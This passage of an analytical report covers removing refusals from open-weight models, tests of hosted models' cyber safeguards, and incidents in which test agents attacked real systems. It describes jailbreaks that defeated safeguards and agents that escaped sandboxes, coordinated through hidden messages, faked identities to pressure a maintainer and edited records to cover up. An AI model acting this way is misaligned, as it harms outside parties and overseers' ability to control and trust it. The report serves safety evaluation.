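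The test may have been a poor fit for the original Gemma models. The original 31B model failed all 100 runs on small coding tasks, which probably understates its ability. In a stricter version of the experiment, which accepted only correctly formatted commands, the original failed all 50 runs because of mistakes with its tools, while the altered copy made such a mistake in only one. The main experiment repaired some common formatting errors, but the gap remained. The original often read the right file but failed to name the flawed function. Telling it that the work was authorised and defensive did not help.

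The extra successes came from locating flaws, checking whether they were reachable and writing reports, and none were exploits. No Gemma model, original or altered, produced the required evidence that a flaw could be triggered or confirmed that a patch worked.

Removing Llama's refusals seems to have damaged the model. The altered copy failed 124 of its 150 runs because it couldn't use the tools properly, compared with 35 for the original. Altered models can also be harder to control. Gemma 26B with its refusals removed did something unsafe in 5.3 per cent of its runs, a category that included trying to leave the test environment.

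### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Type of task | Refusals before removal | Change in success | General ability afterwards | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Single answers | Most requests, except in the smallest Qwen models | Not measured by running code | Knowledge unchanged; answer quality sometimes lower | Larger models have more knowledge to release |
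| Carleo and colleagues | Rewriting one program | From none to all, depending on model and program | −7 to +97 points | Over 93% of programs valid | The 3B gained nothing, the 14B most |
| Wallace and colleagues | Agent | None in the cyber tests | Within the margin of error | Largely unchanged | One size tested |
| David and Gervais | Agent | None by Gemma 31B | −3 to +13 points | Better for Gemma, worse for Llama | Not separable from model family |
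| Zabihi and Pelaseyed | Agent | None found in excerpts | −4 to +12 points | Not tested | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement comes from the type of task. In their direct questions, Dombrowski and colleagues openly asked for help with an attack, and Carleo and colleagues named the flaw they wanted, so in both cases the model had an obvious reason to decline. An agent in a benchmark receives files, tools and an engineering problem in an isolated environment, and it seems to handle this much like any other programming work.

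This limits what removing refusals can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts 98 per cent of its tasks and succeeds in 20 per cent of those, so it solves 19.6 per cent of all tasks. Making it attempt every task would raise that total to only 20 per cent if its skill stayed the same, and would reduce it to 18 per cent if the alteration lowered its success rate to 18 per cent. For a model that originally attempts only 5 per cent of tasks, the same alteration would raise the total from 1 to 18 per cent.

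Removing refusals also helps less on longer tasks. A moderately capable model that doesn't refuse can rewrite a single database query, because that takes only one correct step. An agent may need dozens of correct steps in a row, and one badly formatted command can end the attempt.

The altered copies are another source of variation. Carleo and colleagues made and checked their own, while David and Gervais and Zabihi and Pelaseyed used copies published by others. A published copy may differ from its original in more than its refusals, for instance in its compression or prompt format. A label such as "uncensored" reflects the publisher's intention and doesn't guarantee that only the refusals have changed. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) also compares original and refusal-removed models of the same lineage, on the defensive task of analysing vulnerabilities.

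In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) altered 24 open-weight models using a method aimed at cybersecurity. Cybercrime refusals weakened by an average of 15.5 percentage points, only slightly more than the 13.3 points for refusals about chemical and biological weapons.

The comparisons suggest that refusals in open-weight models mainly stop people who ask directly for something harmful. Refusals have done little to stop an agent that receives the same work as a technical task. An attacker who removes them gets a model that answers more freely but is still limited by its skill. Open-weight models have become more skilled with each generation.

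### Deleting the skill

Since anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, a developer might prefer to release one that lacks the dangerous ability altogether. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested whether existing methods can delete a chosen ability from a finished model. To succeed, a method had to remove the ability, keep it from coming back when someone retrained the model or stripped its refusals, and leave related skills intact. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

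The researchers experimented with harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, on models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. Some experiments targeted facts, such as capital cities and the directors of invented films. Others targeted a skill, programming in Perl, and are more relevant to exploit code because the researchers could run the resulting programs to see whether they worked.

A model can lose the ability to produce a fact and still recognise it. After the deepest edits of one kind, models were much worse at choosing the correct completion of a sentence about geography. But when the researchers compared how strongly the models answered "yes" to each possible answer, the true one still ranked first every time. Testing with only one kind of question can therefore make knowledge seem lost when it is only harder to reach. The edits also damaged other abilities beyond the limit the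 researchers had set.

The model's Perl skill was difficult to remove without damaging its other skills. When the researchers edited the whole 8B model, its Perl declined slowly and then collapsed. The share of test problems it solved fell from 46 to 11 per cent within six training steps, leaving almost no chance to stop at the right moment. In three of five further runs, the model's Bash skill was unacceptably damaged before Perl had fallen far enough. The researchers then added Bash to the material the model was supposed to retain, but all five new runs still damaged Bash first.

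Narrower edits, confined to a single layer of the network, did less damage. All five removed enough Perl ability without exceeding the damage limits. But after further training on eight examples, all five models regained at least half of the ability they had lost.

Proud and Fram also tried to find the parts of a model that hold an ability before editing them. Their four attempts either did no better than untargeted edits or gave inconclusive results.

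Developers often train a model at high numerical precision and release it at a lower one, and the rounding can erase small changes. In early runs with two removal methods, the measured loss of Perl skill was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the copy under training. A developer who tests only the training copy could therefore believe a skill is gone when the released file still has much of it. Rounding also erased some weak attempts to restore a skill, but stronger ones survived, so rounding does not reliably prevent restoration.

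These results don't show that deletion is impossible. The models were small, the stand-ins were harmless, and an ability that did not return might have returned under a longer attack. But exploit writing may well be harder to isolate than Perl, because it depends on reading code, debugging and understanding how programs use memory, which ordinary programmers also need to do. Proud and Fram suggest, without having tested either idea, that disrupting the links between the steps of a dangerous task, or confining risky material to removable parts of the model during its original training, might be easier than erasing each piece of knowledge.

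Developers could also leave material out of the original training. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had no such reduction, not to refuse. The two models then did about equally well on biology questions. Because the reduction was partial and in a different field, this result is weak evidence of what thoroughly removing exploit code would do.

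### The models outsiders cannot test

Only providers can run these comparisons on the strongest hosted models, because outsiders have no access to the parameters. For the biology tests in their gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of o3 that OpenAI does not offer to the public. OpenAI's specialised cyber models are the nearest equivalent in security, though GPT-5.6-Cyber's training also made it more skilled.

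Results from open-weight models may underestimate the effect of removing refusals from a leading hosted model. The agents in these studies seldom refused and often lacked the skill to finish, so removing their refusals could make little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, left 98 per cent of OpenAI's advanced security requests uncompleted even without external screening, and it is far more capable than gpt-oss. The most similar open-weight model compared here is the 14B Qwen, which refused every request but could do nearly all of them. The similarity is limited because Carleo and colleagues asked for a one-line flaw, while OpenAI's requests included whole exploit chains. Only a provider could test how similar the two models are.

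## Independent tests of deployed safeguards

Outside evaluators test the leading hosted models in two ways. They measure what a model can do after the provider switches off its safeguards, which is a capability test, and how much work it takes to get past the safeguards when they are on, which is a safeguard test. How much exploit code an ordinary user can obtain depends on both the model's capability and the difficulty of getting past its safeguards.

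The capability tests in 2026 gave fairly clear results, and by December OpenAI's newest models could break into a well-secured simulated network without help. The safeguard tests are harder to interpret. Experts completely defeated one model's safeguards in about six hours, while members of the public failed to completely defeat another model's in an estimated 1,000 hours. The hours in the two tests are not equivalent, so they can't be used to calculate how much harder one model is to break than the other.

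### A network with no planted way in

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's range "The Last Ones", which imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps, and Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that an expert would need about 20 hours to do it by hand. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, Mythos Preview at first succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

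AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate route in, so solving it is better evidence of real ability than solving a puzzle with a known answer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

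GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Several conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network, so an attack that would have set off alarms in a real company could continue. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Some runs might have failed without that extra access, but the results can't show how many. The gap between the Astra models and Sol is more reliable, if Sol had the same extra access.

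Success against one hardened target does not imply success against another. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, with successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts, however, saw Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. The testers evidently defined "hardened" differently.

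Customers can't switch off OpenAI's safeguards, but the NCSC still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in light of the Zero Energy result, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. One good reason to do so is that equally capable models may soon be available without any provider's safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models did about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so if that gap persists, open-weight models will match it between January and April 2027.

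### What a model attempts without its classifiers

AISI also turned off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers to find out what the model would do unasked. In earlier incidents, including one in AISI's own testing, models given only a cyber evaluation to complete had attacked real outsiders. AISI therefore used another AI system to simulate the whole scenario, so that nothing Astra did could reach a real target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on.)

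OpenAI had found the opposite trend in its own test. It gave models very hard exploit tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. It reported that Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Both results may be right because the scenarios differed, but anyone who relied only on OpenAI's test would have missed the behaviour that AISI found.

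### What the default withholds

Capability tests run with the safeguards off don't measure how much the safeguards block. OpenAI published its own figures on this in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where a model completed a much larger share of proof-of-concept requests with Daybreak Blue access than without it.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, default | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
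|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof of concept | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

OpenAI's August test of more advanced requests had given a very different impression, because Blue access raised Sol's completion rate there only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent. Astra with Blue access still completes only 3.5 per cent of those requests. The simplest explanation is that the models themselves refuse exploit chains but are willing to write a proof of concept, which the external screening then stops. If so, an ordinary user's access to proofs of concept depends almost entirely on the classifiers. (OpenAI has since reserved looser safeguards on Astra for customers with Red approval.)

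OpenAI chose the requests behind these completion rates, so the caveats about its August test apply here too. The rates also cover only users who ask plainly, and someone trying to defeat the safeguards may get much more help.

### Six hours and a thousand hours

In spring 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak made the model produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agentic tasks. Digital Today reported that finding it took about six hours. OpenAI later changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the fix worked.

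The test therefore shows that the safeguards failed in the version AISI attacked, but not how well the repaired version resists attack. It also measured prohibited answers rather than working exploits. However, GPT-5.5 had solved 120 ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's filters off, so a jailbreak that left its abilities intact would have been useful to an attacker.

Anthropic had more reassuring evidence for Fable 5 when it released the model in June. The trade publication SC Media reported that participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked for specific tasks.

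Anthropic also ran automated attacks that could last 400 turns and "rewind" whenever the safeguards blocked them. These succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. The company cautioned that most of the tasks were simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. It had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

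Blocked Fable 5 requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model whose safeguards failed about ten times as often in the same test. This makes sense if the aim is to restrict access to the skill Fable 5 has beyond older models. It does much less to stop a determined user from getting routine exploit code, since that user could have gone directly to Opus 4.8.

### Tests of the GPT-6 models

Four private companies tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. They used a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, in more detail than ordinary users can see. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria, but doesn't say how many hours they spent.

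A jailbreak first had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI would then run the jailbroken model on ExploitBench to measure how much of its capability remained. This is a better test than counting forbidden answers, because some jailbreaks impair a model so much that its exploits stop working. Even if no jailbreak met the criteria, the testers may still have got forbidden answers.

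OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it has put mitigations in place. Its testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. Jailbreaks from earlier models and systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. The people with the most inside knowledge therefore found the new weaknesses, as one would hope if the safeguards are strong. This also suggests that the outside companies' failure to find weaknesses doesn't prove there were none.

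OpenAI separately measured how well its models' trained refusals resist jailbreaks with the production classifiers turned off. Attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts for the test, and half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

| Model | Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
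| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |

The older models were bound to do badly because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. The improvement is probably still real, because Astra also did better than its predecessors against unfamiliar attackers that could adjust their approach over several turns. Cybersecurity was still Astra's weakest category. Astra refused at least 94.7 per cent of the jailbreak prompts about violence and biological weapons.

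A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. OpenAI notes that this may explain some of Luna's higher scores. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, checked for this problem in biology by sending Astra both harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2 per cent for Sol, but it allowed only 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 99 per cent for Sol. A similar outside test with exploit requests would show how much of the GPT-6 models' robustness comes from refusing defenders' legitimate requests.

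### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls, which led the company to withdraw both Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware noted that the order barred even Anthropic's non-citizen staff from using the models. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

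Anthropic responded to the report by Amazon researchers by giving the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. The report demonstrated one exploit, and all eight models that Anthropic tried on it reproduced the demonstration.

The new classifier misses under 1 per cent of cases, and Anthropic says that in those cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so outsiders can't weigh those false alarms against the harmful requests it catches.

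By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier had little benefit, because an attacker it blocked could get the same code from the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The change probably did more to restore the government's confidence than to hinder attackers. Anthropic later unblocked searches for flaws in source code on Fable 5.1, so anyone who asks may now be able to get some of what Amazon's researchers needed a special technique to obtain.

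### Doubts about Anthropic's account

The government had treated Amazon's report as a matter of national security, while Anthropic called the same findings routine defensive work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful outside support, although it reached the public through Anthropic.

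The comparison with weaker models is not conclusive. It covers the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but the same technique might have led Fable 5 to others that weaker models would miss. A model given the right file and a hint about what is wrong also has a much simpler job than one that must search a large program, and Anthropic did not describe what it gave the other models. A convincing test would use the technique on new programs and compare the flaws each model found on its own.

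A researcher has also claimed publicly to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Only Anthropic can check its own records, so it was in the best position to settle the matter, but it also had the most to lose from finding that its safeguards had failed.

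### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no common standard for how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

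| Axis | Question | Scores high if | Scores low if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on many | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
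| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if the provider has no quick fix. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, assessors stop there and rate it CJS-0.

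Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component that many Java programs used. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would rate as serious on the scale. A jailbreak that led a model to the same flaw today would rate zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the attacker would gain nothing.

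By this standard, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same. The scale would have narrowed the argument in June to that one factual question, which a neutral laboratory could have tested in a few days.

Measuring a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools can understate the risk. If jailbroken models from several providers can all write the same exploit, each provider can point to the others and rate its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers can get the exploit from any of the models. The baseline also rises quickly. Open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months, so a jailbreak that is serious in June may add little by December, even if nobody has fixed it.

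The discoverability axis can also mislead. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would score zero on it as long as AISI kept the technique secret. But if one team of experts could find it in six hours, another probably could too. A secret technique that is easy to rediscover should score higher than one that took months to find.

### Hours of effort as a measure of robustness

Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and OpenAI expects that universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind. If they are right, measuring how long a jailbreak takes is more useful than testing whether one is possible. But the times reported so far are hard to compare.

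| Safeguards tested | Who attacked them | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI's experts | About 6 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | OpenAI reproduced and fixed reported jailbreaks |
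| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated search | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the work | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private companies | Not given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Luck alone doesn't easily explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. If every hour of work has the same chance of success and a universal jailbreak takes m hours to find on average, the chance of finding none in t hours is e^(−t/m). At 95 per cent confidence, one success after six hours on GPT-5.5 is consistent with an average between about 1.6 and 237 hours, while a thousand hours without success on Fable 5 implies an average of at least 271 hours. The two ranges don't overlap, so Fable 5 would be the harder target.

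But these hours aren't directly comparable, because experts did AISI's six hours of work, while anyone could enter the public bounty. The bounty's 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours average one every 36 seconds, which suggests that many were quick variations or came from scripts. Hours worked by separate people also don't simply add up. If a jailbreak takes one expert 50 hours of continuous work, a hundred people who each give up after ten hours won't find it, despite working 1,000 hours in total.

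A tester who can see which safeguard blocked a request learns more from each failure than a member of the public does, so the time such a tester takes probably understates the time an outsider would need. OpenAI may also move suspicious accounts to stricter settings or ban them, which a tester with official permission may never face.

However, only the first attacker has to find a universal jailbreak. Once someone publishes or sells it, the next user needs only minutes. The time it takes to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to how many people will use it before the provider notices and blocks it. That number depends on monitoring and on the speed of repairs. Both companies have or are setting up round-the-clock teams to handle jailbreak reports, and Anthropic accepts reports from outside researchers through HackerOne.

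Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure of testing. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Providers already count much of their own testing in GPU-hours, each roughly the work of one AI chip for an hour. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The estimate of 200,000 for Astra covers only one part of the work and excludes the computing that the attacking models used. Newer attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red also get more done with the same amount of computing, so the lower figure does not mean that OpenAI tested Astra less thoroughly. Because attack tools improve, a safeguard that withstood 1,000 hours of attack in June may not withstand 1,000 hours in December.

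The hours needed to break a safeguard are most informative when the same team, with the same access, attacks successive versions of it. Evaluators could then report how long each successful attack took and how many working exploits the jailbroken model produced. They could also repeat the attack after the provider repairs the safeguard, a step still missing for GPT-5.5.

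## Case reports of misuse and accidents

Criminals and spies have obtained working exploit code from hosted AI models, apparently without special access. In the known accidents, by contrast, testers had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards, and the models then attacked real systems while trying to finish an exercise.

### What attackers obtained

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyberattackers the company caught using Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus between December 2025 and August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, covers attackers' use of Google's Gemini and some attacks Google investigated elsewhere. The table lists the cases most relevant to exploit code.

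| Attackers | Model and access | Code or help they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Hosted Claude | Working exploits for several families of network and security appliances |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Hosted Claude, through stolen keys | Working exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs websites |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang | Hosted Claude, partly through stolen keys | Tools for exploring networks and copying data in bulk |
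| Russian espionage group | Hosted Claude | Malware rebuilt whenever security products detected it |
| Group linked to China | Gemini, with a false purpose | Research into flaws in routers and other devices |
| North Korean group APT45 | Probably Gemini | Analysis of published flaws and checks on proofs of concept |
| Criminals planning a mass attack | Unidentified model, probably not Gemini | Exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker |

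Neither company mentions vetted access in any of these cases, so the hosted models were presumably running with their ordinary safeguards. Anthropic does not report how the attackers explained their work to Claude. Google found that the group linked to China had invented a legitimate-sounding reason for its research.

The Chinese-speaking group came closest to mass-producing exploits. It had Claude reverse-engineer the software inside network appliances, suggest possible flaws, write exploits for them and test the code on lab copies until it worked. One such process produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. The group also tried to exploit the same kinds of appliance at government organisations in several countries. Two of its members were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was applying for offensive work at another, so the case doesn't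 show that a novice could do the same.

The hacktivist worked alone and had Claude write and debug the WordPress exploit in a single session. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password and worked on at least four websites. The attacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic linked to this campaign.

Google reported the first case in which it believed attackers had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with its use. Google inferred that AI was involved from the style of the code, which included textbook-like comments and an invented severity score. Google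 did not identify the model, so the case doesn't show whether the model had default safety settings or, if it did, whether they failed.

These attackers wanted more than exploits. The ShinyHunters affiliates usually got in with stolen credentials, and Anthropic considers the use of AI throughout an attack a greater risk than its use for writing exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) had already reported malware in active use that could change its behaviour while running. Anthropic reported in the same month that a suspected state-sponsored group was using AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement.

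### Stolen access

Several attackers used Claude through other customers' accounts. They collected API keys, the codes that let a program use an account, from public code, apps and websites where companies had accidentally left them. The hacktivist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month, and its requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Checking a customer's identity at sign-up doesn't stop this, because the account belongs to a real customer.

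A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Anthropic also reports that groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. A key stolen from an approved customer would presumably come with that customer's looser safeguards, so providers have good reason to attach account-security conditions to such access.

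Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is consistent with its claim that the models' safeguards work, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months covered, and Mythos was available only to selected customers. Attackers blocked on Fable could also have switched to Opus.

### Open-weight models and automated attacks

Attackers also use models that no provider controls. In September 2026, SecurityBrief Asia reported, citing Google's research, that attackers had used both commercial and open-weight models to develop exploit prototypes. None of the detailed cases above involves someone who was refused by a hosted model and then switched to an open-weight one. Providers would struggle to document such a switch because they would see the refusals but not what the attacker did next on a private machine.

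In September Google had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous system for exploiting unknown flaws. Two months later it reported a system called exploit_agent, which Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, attributes to Russian-speaking hackers. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, explains that the system examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked computers that had not installed the updates. Google found stolen data on the hackers' server but did not disclose how many organisations they had successfully attacked.

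The two findings are compatible because exploit_agent used flaws that software makers had already fixed. Anthropic cited this danger when it blocked automatic exploit generation by default. Whether a provider's default failed here depends on whether the hackers used a hosted model or their own copy of an open-weight one.

### AISI's testing incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the traffic to an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The evaluation included 122 runs across seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

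AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that several cases came close to causing it.

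AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for the evaluation. It also gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not tell them to leave outside systems alone. Some prompts contained a mistake that led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. Some agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't explain every case.

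Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it would be with independent runs, where one this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

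### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their ability to write exploits. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol agents also took part, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private data. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, was not involved.

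The agents were working on ExploitGym without direct internet access, but they could download software through a shared internal service. They found previously unknown flaws in this service that let them reach the internet, and they also used it to leave messages for one another. Some agents then looked for the test answers on Hugging Face, where they combined login credentials that others had exposed with more unknown flaws. They ran their own code on dozens of servers and copied private source code.

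These agents found and exploited unknown flaws in real systems without human direction, which Google had not yet seen in attacks. In that respect, the accident is stronger evidence of what the models can do than any of the misuse cases.

The models ran without OpenAI's production classifiers, system prompts, or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had also disabled monitoring meant to catch agents acting outside their test environment.

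Some monitoring worked. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. They decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI eventually took the compromised service offline, repaired it and resumed testing. It did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

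The agents seem to have looked for other routes because some tasks were impossible. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Training also contributed. OpenAI found that the research model had increasingly probed systems outside its task during one of its training runs, and had sometimes been rewarded for it.

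### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three cases in July, and the company found a fourth in August.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
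|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software; 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Carried on |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
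| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this in depth by September |

All four evaluations came from an outside partner, Irregular. Each model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Nobody had specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

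The models ran without the cyber classifiers that accompany Anthropic's public releases. In the first three cases, they also lacked the usual monitoring for misuse but kept their safety training. Anthropic says the methods in those cases were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. Most of the damage therefore did not require the advanced exploit skills that the classifiers are meant to block.

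In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It revised this view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 test with altered evidence. In the reruns, the model kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified finishing the task.

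### Did the relaxed settings cause the harm?

| | Missing safeguards | Safeguards still in place | Route to real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Developers' cyber classifiers | Models' alignment training; general security monitoring | Internet left open on purpose |
| OpenAI | Classifiers, production system prompts, auto-review | Network isolation; some security monitoring | Unknown flaws in an internal service |
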